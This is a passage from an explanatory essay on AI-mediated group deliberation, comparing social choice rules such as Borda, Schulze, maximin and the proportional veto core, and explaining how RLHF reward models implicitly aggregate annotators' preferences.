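An average rise in agreement could come from pleasing the majority and ignoring everyone else. To check, Tessler and colleagues divided each group into a majority and a minority by whether members initially agreed or disagreed with the position. They then used text embeddings, which turn text into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They estimated how much each opinion had contributed by finding the mixture of members' opinions that came closest to the winning statement.

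In the first statements, majority and minority views had weight in proportion to their numbers. If four people in a group wanted a lower voting age and one didn't, the opponent's view would have had about a fifth of the weight. After the critiques, the minority had more than its proportional share. This may be because the people least happy with the first statement had more to criticise, and the system used what they wrote.

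Christopher Summerfield, another of the researchers, told reporters that the system seems broadly to respect the majority's view while trying not to leave the minority feeling "deeply disenfranchised". But participants did not notice any special care for minorities. According to a summary in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* series, the AI's statements presented the majority position better than the human ones did, but did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's.

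Embeddings can also miss what a minority cares about most. A statement that reads "some of us would like a referendum, but we believe Parliament should decide" has much in common with the accountant's paragraph, but it rejects the accountant's only demand. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* acknowledges a related flaw in the measure, which is that common ground is often a new idea that no mixture of the original opinions would capture.

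Chooi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the minority's influence was an average across many groups, and the Schulze method does not guarantee it in any particular one. If three of a group's five members slightly prefer a draft that the other two detest, the method can choose that draft. An average also does little to protect a minority that is small everywhere. Melanie Garson, an expert in conflict resolution at University College London, told the Taipei Times that some minorities might be too small to influence a statement and yet bear a disproportionate share of its consequences.

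### Three places where unfairness can enter

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* treats drafting statements, predicting preferences and counting votes as separate stages. This is useful because the accountant could lose unfairly at any stage, and fixing one would not fix the others.

Drafting comes first, so if none of the 64 drafts mentions a referendum, no counting method can produce a statement that does. The researchers took no steps to make the drafts diverse beyond preventing the model from submitting identical text twice. The essay suggests that the drafts as a set should reflect the group's spread of opinion, while single drafts lean towards different sides so that the election has real alternatives. For now, critiques offer a partial remedy, since the accountant can complain that the referendum is missing and the next drafts may include it.

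Errors in predicting preferences are harder for participants to see. The reward model predicts each person's preferences from one paragraph, and people differ in how well they write down their views. The essay warns that language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or come from groups underrepresented in the training data. The retired teacher belongs to the age group that was scarce among the 2,110. If the model predicted the teacher's preferences wrongly, it might discard the drafts the teacher would have ranked first, and the teacher would never know they had existed. The real vote can't correct this, because it covers only the four finalists.

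The simulated election contributed most to the system's success, so its predictions need to be accurate. The essay proposes showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. The system could also ask a clarifying question when a participant's preferences are unclear. Both ideas seem sensible, but few people will check a predicted ranking of 64 paragraphs about the voting age, so an interface would have to pick out the predictions that changed the result.

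Counting is the most visible stage, because the rule is explicit and anyone can rerun the count. A designer who wants to give minorities more influence can replace the Schulze method with a rule that does so. But a fair count still gives the wrong result if the predictions it counts are wrong. The accountant could read the whole counting rule without discovering that the model had predicted the ballot incorrectly.

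People can also try to game the system by exaggerating their written opinions, which are used to simulate their ballots. The Schulze method only removes the incentive to exaggerate scores, which it ignores. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that someone who submits a very extreme opinion might influence the model more than others do, and that the system has few safeguards against coordinated input. Campaigners in a real consultation would have far more motive to try this than participants in a paid experiment.

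### Larger groups

All these results come from groups of about five people, but many proposed uses involve thousands. In 2022 the obstacle to using larger groups was partly technical, because the model could take in only a handful of opinions at once. That limit has largely gone, as the leading models could handle about a thousand times as much text in 2025 as in 2022.

As with AI summaries of public consultations, people still can't easily check whether the statement leaves out an important view or includes an invented one. A system designed to win the approval of 1,000 people may also produce a short, bland statement because that is the safest option.

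*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* proposes hierarchical aggregation, in which the system combines small groups step by step. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would help each table agree on a statement, then look for agreement within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. This would produce 111 statements, and residents could inspect any of them to see where a view had dropped out.

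The seating plan would matter, however. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 residents want a referendum. If each sits at a different table, each is outnumbered nine to one, and the demand might appear in none of the table statements. If they fill ten tables in the same cluster, the demand will appear in that cluster's statement and reach the final round with the support of one cluster in ten. The same opinions could therefore give different results, much as constituency boundaries can decide an election. Random seating would stop anyone from rigging the plan, but it would also scatter small minorities across the tables. Nobody has yet shown how well the method works in practice, and an experiment could measure this effect by seating the same people in several ways.

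### Live discussion and binding decisions

The participants in these experiments never spoke to each other. This prevents anyone from dominating the conversation and may make people franker because no one is watching, but it also removes much of what people usually mean by deliberation. After the talk that The GovLab summarised, the philosopher Jose L. Marti asked whether the system helps people reason their way to agreement or merely refines the common ground they already have. Tessler accepted that the approach is "minimally deliberative" and that it loses emotional cues and personal bonds. Garson similarly complained that participants can't explain how they feel to people on the other side, so they have less chance to develop empathy for them.

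Personal bonds matter more in some settings than in others. Neighbours who have to share a street after the vote may need trust more than they need a well-written statement, while a government that only wants to know what a population thinks could manage without the bonds. The experiments did not measure whether an agreement lasts once people have to live with it.

In an interview for The Naked Scientists' *AI can help us find common ground*, Summerfield also said that the researchers had not checked the responses for accuracy, whereas the mediators of citizens' juries do some fact-checking. If the youth worker had misremembered the turnout figures from Austria and the others found them persuasive, the error could have ended up in the group's statement.

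Finally, no law or budget depended on what the groups said. It is easier to accept a statement like "any change should come with better teaching about politics" when no change is planned. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* leaves open whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real, and the system is not intended to make binding policy by itself. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, go further, calling binding decisions a dangerously misguided use of such tools. They argue that a collective will doesn't exist independently of the procedure for finding it, so a group statement is one of several reasonable pictures of what people want. They say it should serve as a compass, helping people see possible directions but leaving them to choose the route.

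## What does the rule for combining preferences decide?

Suppose an AI offers three drafts to the five people who disagree about the voting age. Draft A would lower the age to 16. Draft B calls for giving young people more say and better teaching about politics, but doesn't specify a voting age. Draft C is draft B in slightly clumsier words. Each person scores every draft from 0 to 10.

| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
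|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant, father, youth worker (each) | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Teacher, accountant (each) | 0 | 6 | 5 |

An aggregation rule turns scores or rankings like these into one choice. The mathematical study of such rules, social choice theory, began in the 18th century with Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Here are five rules and their results:

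- The utilitarian sum adds up the scores. A gets 30, B gets 27 and C gets 22, so A wins.
- The Nash product multiplies them. A gets 0, because two people scored it 0, while B gets 4,500 and C gets 1,600. B wins.
- Maximin picks the draft whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are 0, 5 and 4, so B wins.
- The Borda count uses only rankings, and gives a draft one point each time a voter ranks another draft below it. A gets 6, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins.
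- The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, picks A, because A beats both B and C by three votes to two. An option that beats every other head to head, as A does, is called the Condorcet winner.

Given the same five people's opinions, two rules pick A and three pick B. A is an odd choice if the text will carry the heading "What we agree on", since two of the five scored it 0. But if the group is deciding what the law should be, A's three supporters can fairly complain that B gives them nothing they asked for.

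If draft C is deleted, A now beats B under the Borda count by 3 points to 2, even though C was nobody's first choice and offers nothing that B lacks. C had been helping B because all five people ranked B above C, while only three ranked A above it. Under Borda, then, whoever drafts the slate can decide the result. A language model that tends to write mild drafts could do so without anyone intending it. The other four rules give the same winner with or without C.

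If nobody specifies a rule for combining preferences, a chatbot will usually pick an option without asking. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three current models two people's ratings of five options, where one option had the highest total and another had the highest minimum. The models recommended a single option 93% to 98% of the time. With made-up ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended the option with the highest total in 95.5% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 43.9%. With real film ratings, those figures fell to 55.6% and 26.9%. Claude's choice changed about one time in five when the identical prompt was repeated.

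All three models followed a rule without mistakes when Du told them which one to use. When the users said that the model should not decide how to trade off their preferences, the models almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked the users to choose. These were simple problems with two people and numerical ratings, so a mediator working from written opinions may behave differently. Still, it seems that one sentence in the prompt can get a model to tell users about the choice of rule.

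Machine learning has the same problem more generally. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that many systems already combine people's preferences by rules that nobody has examined as such, including the Borda count implicit in some preference training.

### How much extra weight for the least satisfied?

The sum, the Nash product and maximin belong to one family. Bakker and colleagues, who built the Habermas Machine's predecessor, used this formula to combine predicted agreement scores u₁ to uₙ:

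W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α, which is zero or more, sets how heavily the rule penalizes inequality. At α = 0, the formula gives the average, which ranks drafts in the same order as the sum. At α = 1, the formula is undefined, and the nth root of the Nash product replaces it. As α grows towards infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

For the five people, the rule picks A only when α is below about 0.17. At α = 0.5, A scores 3.6 and B scores 5.4. So if a designer cares even slightly about inequality, the rule picks B, though the exact threshold depends on those two zeros.

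Each rule in the family has a known weakness. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) points out that the average is the same for a balanced result and a lopsided one with the same total, and that the minimum may not change when someone other than the worst-off person gains. The Nash product avoids both problems as long as every score is positive.

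Changing α made little difference in an experiment by Bakker and colleagues. People rated statements that the team's system had selected by the average, the Nash product or the minimum. The team expected each rule to do best by its own measure, but none did. The only difference larger than chance was the opposite of what they expected: the least satisfied members were happier with statements selected by the average than with those selected by the minimum.

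Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the average already helped dissenters a lot. The set of drafts may also explain the result, because they all came from a model trained to write good consensus statements. If none of them resembled draft A, the rules had little room to pick different drafts. Maximin is also fragile when a model predicts the scores, since one wrong prediction about one person can change the minimum. The choice of rule probably matters most when some drafts delight one side and appal the other.

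A system can also try to satisfy the least satisfied person while it writes. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a system that searches possible continuations of a sentence for wording that suits that person. This could help when the slate would otherwise contain no good compromise.

### Is the teacher's six worth more than the father's?

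Adding scores assumes that a point means the same from everyone. Bakker and colleagues explicitly made this assumption for simplicity. But the teacher and the accountant may be people who never give anything more than a 6. If one of their points is worth more than 1.25 points from the other three people, B has the higher total, and we can't tell from the scores whether it is.

Several ways of rescaling everyone's scores seem fair, but they can pick different winners. If each person's scores are stretched so that their worst draft gets 0 and their best gets 1, A wins by 3 to 2.5. If each person's scores are instead scaled to add up to 1, B wins by about 1.9 to 1.6. Both methods treat the five people alike. The same choice arises with far higher stakes in allocating donated hearts. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages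 people's priorities for allocation after scaling each person's set of weights to the same length, and acknowledges that another common scale was available.

The Nash product partly avoids the problem. Doubling the teacher's scores doubles every draft's product, so the winner stays the same. But the winner can change with where zero is set, and adding 20 to every score in the table moves A ahead of B. Using maximin doesn't require knowing how much a point is worth, but it does require knowing who is worse off, so here we have to assume that the teacher's 0 is worse than the father's 5.

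The economist John Harsanyi argued from assumptions about rational choice under risk that people's welfare should be added together. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that his argument leads to a weighted sum, whose weights reflect comparisons between people's welfare. The argument doesn't supply these weights, so a developer still has to find them.

Adding one person's utility to another's seemed to make no sense to Kenneth Arrow, another economist. His view is hard to accept in extreme cases, since a family about to lose its home plainly has more at stake than a neighbour about to lose a parking space. But a developer can't use such a rough judgement to decide whether one of the teacher's points is worth 1 or 1.25 of the father's.

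AI can't yet reliably measure such strengths from text. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) had several language models score how strongly texts supported or opposed a value, and the scores differed in direction 48% of the time. The rate fell to 29% when the models ranked texts instead.

Using rankings avoids comparing how strongly people feel, but it discards information that most people would consider relevant. Suppose the three supporters had scored A at 5.1 instead of 10, so that they barely preferred it to B, while the other two still detested it. A's total would fall to 15.3, and B would easily win on total score. No ranking would change, so the Schulze method would still pick A.

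### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's own response was to work with rankings alone. As a graduate student, he asked which rules could turn any set of individual rankings into a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that such a rule might have to meet:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works whatever rankings people submit.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
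- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five when there are more than two options.

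Simple majority voting can fail to produce a consistent group ranking. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The Borda count fails on independence. Suppose the teacher and the accountant move draft C below A. Nobody has changed how they rank A against B, but A now beats B by 8 points to 7. This also gives the teacher and the accountant a reason to lie. If they really like C least, they can still make B win by pretending to prefer C to A.

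The Schulze method also violates independence. In the earlier example of nine voters whose majorities formed a cycle, it ranked A above C, though five of the nine preferred C to A. If all nine moved B to last place, C would win, even though no one had changed their mind about A and C.

The theorem rules out a perfect method of counting rankings, so the developer of an AI mediator has to choose among imperfect ones. The political scientist William Riker and others drew the stronger conclusion that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. That is a serious challenge to anyone who hopes to compute the "will of humanity" from a table of everyone's preferences. The theorem is less of a problem for a group that only wants a statement its members can accept, because the group can knowingly give up independence and still get a sensible result.

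The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, such as the Habermas Machine's final vote between the original winner and the revised statement (though something else has to select those two). It also doesn't show that people's actual preferences will cause a problem. If the drafts differed only in the age they proposed, and each of the five liked an age less the further it was from their favourite, majority votes could never cycle. Arrow's framework also doesn't cover rules that use scores, which is why the sum, the product and maximin can all produce a group ranking. But these rules require the comparisons between people that Arrow wanted to avoid.

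A group statement usually makes several connected claims, and majority votes on those claims can also contradict each other. Suppose three people consider whether 16-year-olds know enough to vote, whether everyone who knows enough should have the vote, and whether 16-year-olds should therefore have it. One says yes to all three. Another accepts only the first claim, and the last person accepts only the second. Each person's views are consistent, but majorities accept the first two claims and reject the third, which follows from them. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that, except in simple cases, no rule meets six conditions that include treating people alike, settling each claim separately and always giving a consistent result.

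Voting on whole drafts avoids the contradiction, since each draft can be internally consistent. But voters can then approve a draft containing a claim that most of them would have rejected, because they like the rest of it.

### When there is always another draft

An AI mediator can always write more drafts, so any set it offers is only a sample of what it could have written. Chooi and colleagues therefore define common ground relative to all the drafts a model might write, weighting each by how likely the model is to write it.

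They adapt a criterion that Hervé Moulin, an economist, introduced in 1981, called the proportional veto core. A coalition of people can block a statement if they all prefer a large enough share of the possible drafts to it, and smaller coalitions need a larger share. A coalition of 40% of the population needs more than 60% of the drafts, and one of 10% needs more than 90%. In general, a coalition blocks a statement if:

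share of drafts that all its members prefer > 1 − coalition's share of the population + ε

Here ε is a tolerance, and a larger ε makes blocking harder. The core contains every statement that no coalition can block.

Suppose the model writes A, B and C equally often, and ε is 0. The teacher and the accountant are 40% of the group and prefer two-thirds of the drafts to A, so they block it. All five people prefer B to C, so they block C. The three supporters of A could block B only if they preferred more than 40% of the drafts to it. They prefer only A, which is 33% of the drafts, so B is the only one left.

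Chooi and colleagues contrast the veto criterion with the Schulze method, using an example in which a model writes 99 neutral summaries and one insult to a minority. If voters treat the summaries as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method picks the insult. Under the veto criterion, any minority of more than 1% that prefers every summary to the insult can block it.

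But under this criterion, the result depends heavily on which drafts the model tends to write. If the model writes only A and B, equally often, the teacher and the accountant prefer only half the drafts to A and can no longer block it. The three supporters can now block B, so A is the only statement left. As with Borda, the result depends on whether the drafts include a near copy of B. Chooi and colleagues accept this dependence, and say that the distribution of drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

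One of their suggestions is to pick people at random and have the model write from each one's perspective. This could remove the protection for minorities. If the three supporters' drafts all resembled A and the other two resembled B, A would make up 60% of the drafts and again be the only option left. The veto helps a minority most when the model writes many compromise drafts.

To find a statement, the system collects drafts, then repeatedly picks a person at random and deletes the draft that person likes least, until one is left. With 100 copies each of A, B and C, the teacher and the accountant would make about 120 of the 299 deletions, enough to remove every copy of A. The others would delete C and then start on B, and the last draft would be a copy of B.

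Chooi and colleagues prove that this procedure very probably finds a statement in the core, within the tolerance ε. The number of drafts it needs grows roughly with 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the size of the population. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. A set of roughly 1/ε drafts will usually contain a good statement, but working out which one it is takes far more.

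For a tolerance of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the formula requires about 10,800 drafts. That is a small number for a country of 60 million people, but the first person would have to find their least favourite among 10,800 paragraphs. People could compare two drafts at a time, which is easier but takes many more questions. In practice, a model would probably have to predict which drafts people would delete, and the guarantee would then depend on how accurate those predictions are.

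The experiments suggest that much smaller sets of statements can work. For each of six topics, Chooi and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5 mini, play 100 American voters with varied backgrounds, write a statement for each and rank all the statements. Each rule picked a winner using only 20 voters and 20 statements. They then calculated the smallest tolerance at which nobody could block the winner, so lower is better. On abortion, a veto rule averaged 0.0008, Borda 0.0075 and Schulze 0.0108. Plurality, which counts only first choices, averaged 0.0865, worse than the 0.0609 for a statement picked at random.

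The veto rule's success is unsurprising because the test measured what that rule is designed to achieve. Schulze's result is better than it looks, because a tolerance of about one percentage point was enough to protect its winners. Plurality's poor result is more informative, and the standard rules ranked in the same order on real preference data.

The researchers also asked a GPT model to write a common-ground statement. With a mixed electorate it did fairly well, scoring 0.0103 on abortion when it knew only the topic. When all the simulated voters were conservative, it scored 0.2775, worse than a random statement (0.1751) and the veto rule (0.0013). Giving the model descriptions of the voters lowered its score to 0.1065. Real conservatives might rank the statements differently from a model playing them, but the result is a good reason to count a group's preferences when possible rather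 than let a model guess what the group has in common.

### Asking which value is wiser

Every rule so far starts from what people prefer. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) instead combine judgements about which value is wiser in a given context. They think that averaging values or picking the most popular ones ignores how people's circumstances differ and how people learn.

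By a value they mean a criterion that someone uses in making choices and that matters for its own sake. If you are choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, "is it open?" is only a practical test, but "can we talk intimately there?" expresses a value. Their method, moral graph elicitation, has four steps:

1. A chatbot asks each participant how an AI should respond to a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It steers the conversation away from slogans towards what the participant has paid attention to in their own choices, and summarises the answer on a "values card".
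2. The system merges cards that express the same value.
3. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants say whether each person became wiser. A value is wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, perhaps because it clarifies what mattered about the old value or balances it with other concerns.
4. If a majority agrees, the system draws an arrow from the old value to the wiser one, for that context only. PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links, then finds the leading values. Being wiser than a highly ranked value counts for more than being wiser than an obscure one.

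Unlike a weighted sum, the resulting graph can leave a hard choice between values undecided. In a question about a boy who refuses to do his homework, participants judged igniting curiosity wiser than instilling discipline, since both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity is the better way to reach it. They ranked neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment above the other.

In a trial with 500 Americans and three contentious questions, the method produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants where their own value was placed, next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. On the abortion question, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in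 a simple vote count. This result covers only one value on one question, but it suggests that the method can find relevant experience without anyone naming the experts beforehand.

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that this extra information could help overcome the impasses Arrow's theorem revealed, though they don't work out how. As they say, the theorem covers only rankings, but a majority vote creates each arrow, and such votes can still form cycles. The trial produced one small cycle, which the researchers left out of the final count.

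The interviews also remove a lot of conflict before anyone votes. One participant first said that abortion was murder, and ended up with a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that this would include Muslims and Buddhists, and approved the card only for fellow Christians. The leading value in that part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", and the claim that abortion is wrong had disappeared. People can agree much more easily on how a chatbot should advise a frightened girl than on whether abortion is wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues regard claims like "abortion is wrong" as ideological statements and look for the personal values beneath them, but many people who oppose abortion would say they care about the claim itself.

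GPT-4 may also have influenced the votes, because it had instructions to make each move from one value to another look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Showing some participants the same two values in the opposite order would help measure this influence.

The five people might well agree that helping the young take part in politics is a wiser aim than winning the argument about the voting age, but they would still have to decide whether 16-year-olds can vote. Klingefjord and colleagues expect some conflicts to have no balancing value. For those, they suggest giving people separate, personalised models or using another method, such as voting. A country can't have a separate voting age for each side, so the five would again have to choose a rule for counting votes.

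## What did training already decide about whose preferences count?

Anyone who builds an AI mediator today will probably start from a commercial chatbot, which its developer has already trained on annotators' choices between pairs of answers. Where the annotators disagreed, training had to combine their preferences by some rule. The five people have no say in that rule, even though they can choose how to count their own votes. It affects which drafts the chatbot tends to write, and under several counting rules the mix of drafts can decide which one wins.

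### One score for everyone

In RLHF, a reward model gives each answer a score, r. Suppose an annotator chose answer y⁺ over answer y⁻. The standard penalty for that comparison, called the Bradley-Terry loss, is:

loss = log(1 + e^−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer is two points ahead, and rises to 2.13 if the chosen answer is two points behind. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss over all comparisons.

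The Habermas Machine uses the same curve to predict one participant's preferences, but here each answer gets a single score for all annotators. If 80% of annotators prefer one answer to another, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1.39, which predicts an 80% chance of choosing the first. The gap would be the same if every annotator were equally undecided and chose the first answer four times out of five. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

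### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under ideal conditions, a reward model trained this way ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the share of annotators who prefer it to a rival, averaged over the rivals in the data.

The proof is short. Take one request to the chatbot. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer answer y to answer z, and let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) be the share that the reward model predicts from a gap of x points. When the total loss is at its minimum, no small change in y's score can reduce it, so the slope of the loss with respect to r(y) is zero. That slope is proportional to the average, over all rivals z, of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z). Setting it to zero gives:

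average of P(y, z) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is y's Borda count. The right side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with it. So if one answer has a higher Borda count than another, it must also have a higher score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed what it implies when the tournament matches are replaced by the judgements of people who want different things.

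The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so that the developer knows the exact share for every pair. It also assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score, regardless of the scores it gives to others. A real reward model is trained on only a tiny sample of possible comparisons, and adjusting its score for one answer changes its scores for many others.

These limits can make the result worse than a Borda count. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward model which adds up weighted features of an answer cannot reproduce the Borda count. A Borda count never overrules a unanimous preference, but Halpern and colleagues describe cases where such a model gives the lower score to an answer that every annotator prefers, because that fits the rest of the data better.

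### Which answers benefit

If the five people were the annotators and their three drafts were the answers, the ideal reward model would put draft B first, although three of the five like draft A best. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a similar result as counterintuitive. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers over ones with intense but divided support, and that its critics complain it rewards blandness.

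Intense support can also come from people with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families, and when the company asks for feedback, they prefer answers that don't spend time on the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. RLHF then trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but poorer students lose information they need to work out whether they can afford college.

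The Borda count has this effect because it measures how often each person would prefer an answer to its rivals, not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues say this can be an advantage because following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that if people's opinions vary independently and in the same way for every answer, the learned ranking normally matches the ranking by average benefit. Contested political questions rarely meet this condition, because some answers divide people far more than others.

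Training combines conflicting values in the same way it combines the preferences of people who disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the pairs of answers and the less harmful one in the other half. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for one trained on both halves. Training on the combined data had set a tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness that nobody had chosen.

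Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range suggests that the annotators disagreed or applied different standards. When the researchers judged answers by the bottom of that range, the best version rated the harmful answer higher only 13.4% of the time, and was almost as good at recognising helpful answers. This protects people from answers that some annotators strongly disliked, but it wouldn't help the poorer students, who badly need an answer that too few people support.

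### Small choices that change the rule

Developers often ask several annotators about each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice, which looks like routine data cleaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, this step changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. Draft A wins two such votes, B wins one and C wins none, so A replaces B at the top.

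Having only one annotator judge each pair has a similar effect. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF then always favours the Condorcet winner if there is one. This doesn't contradict the Borda theorem, because with one label per pair, every contest is a majority vote of one person. The winner is the Condorcet winner of those particular labels, and different annotators might have produced another.

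A developer can also change the voting rule deliberately. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that the loss function determines the voting rule, and proposes loss functions designed to reproduce Copeland's rule and others.

The next stage of training can magnify a narrow majority. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer one answer and 45% prefer another, and the original language model was equally likely to write either. In the standard formula, the developer sets a number for how strongly training should pursue high scores. With a setting of 1, the trained model would match the annotators' split. With a setting of 10, it would write the more popular answer 88% of the time.

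Near-copies of an answer can also change the scores, just as the clumsier draft C helped B to win under the Borda count. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that standard reward learning is vulnerable to this. They also built an example using the request "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, the reward model scored descriptions about romance highest. After the researchers added near-copies of some answers, it scored descriptions about art highest.

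Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to answers that closely resemble others. In the Paris example, this kept the scores for all three topics roughly the same with or without the copies in the data. They designed the example to show the problem, and say it doesn't show how often copies matter in practice. Somebody also has to decide what counts as similar, since a draft that proposes a voting age of 16 may differ by only one word from a draft that proposes 17.

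### How much can be lost by hiding strength of preference?

An invented example shows what comparisons leave out. Suppose one student in five is poor. An answer that mentions the grant is worth 1 to that student and 0 to each of the other four. An answer that uses the space for something else is worth 0 to the poor student and 0.1 to each of the others. On average, mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 per student, and leaving it out is worth 0.08.

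People don't always pick the answer that is better for them, but they are more likely to when the difference is large. A number called β measures how reliably they pick it. If β is 5, the poor student picks the grant answer 99% of the time, and each of the others picks it 38% of the time. Overall, the grant answer wins almost exactly half the comparisons. The data would look the same if nobody cared either way, even though the grant answer is worth 2.5 times as much on average.

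Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss. They define distortion as the highest average benefit that a model could have given its users, divided by the average benefit that the trained model does give them, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of what was possible. The bounds depend on whether training has to keep the model close to its original behaviour, as developers usually require:

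| | No limit on how far the model can change | Model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any bound |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible guarantee | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The result in the last row assumes each person makes only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove it with a population much like the students. If there are many answers, only one mentions the grant, and every pair looks evenly matched, any method can only guess which answer is the valuable one. At β = 5, the exact limit on distortion is about 2.5.

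The exponential result comes from a stranger case with three answers. Most people find the first slightly useful, the second useless and the third excellent. A tiny minority finds only the second useful. Nearly all the comparisons are between the third answer and one of the first two, which usually loses. But the second answer can lose slightly less often than the first because of the minority's support, and so get a higher score. If the original model almost never wrote the third answer, and training has to keep the new model close to the original, the choice is effectively between the first two. RLHF then favours the second, which nearly everyone finds useless.

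Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem because it doesn't reduce the comparisons to one score per answer. It trains a model whose answers are preferred at least half the time, on average, over those of any other permitted model. If one answer beats every other head to head, and nothing limits how far the model can change, the model always gives that answer, which for the five people is draft A. If the majorities form a cycle, the model chooses among the answers at random.

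So the method with the best guarantee would choose draft A, which two of the five people scored at 0. That choice fits the measure, because distortion is about average benefit and A has the highest total. But we can learn little from a low distortion about how people in the minority fare. Like any average, the measure also relies on comparing one person's benefit with another's.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, defended RLHF. Nika Haghtalab worked on both the reply and the original paper. The reply studied a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores, and found that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and the answers the original model tends to write. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly as β × B, where B is a limit on the logarithm of that mismatch. If no answer is more than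 1,000 times as common in one source as in the other, B is about 7. When the two sources match, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible.

The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users have diverse preferences. I think that is right about average benefit, and it gives developers a practical reason to collect comparisons between answers their own model would write. But the best possible guarantee is a distortion of about 2.5 at β = 5, so a "decent" method could still deliver less than half of the achievable benefit in a bad case.

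Better data could help more than a better formula. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one reveals enough about the mix of preferences to optimise for any measure of welfare, including ones that favour the worst off. How long people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

Another option is to give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the Nash guarantee to every group the developer names in advance, even if the groups overlap. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. This would suit the college chatbot, which could mention the grant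 to the students who need it. It is much less useful to a mediator, because all five people must read the same statement.

### Who the annotators are

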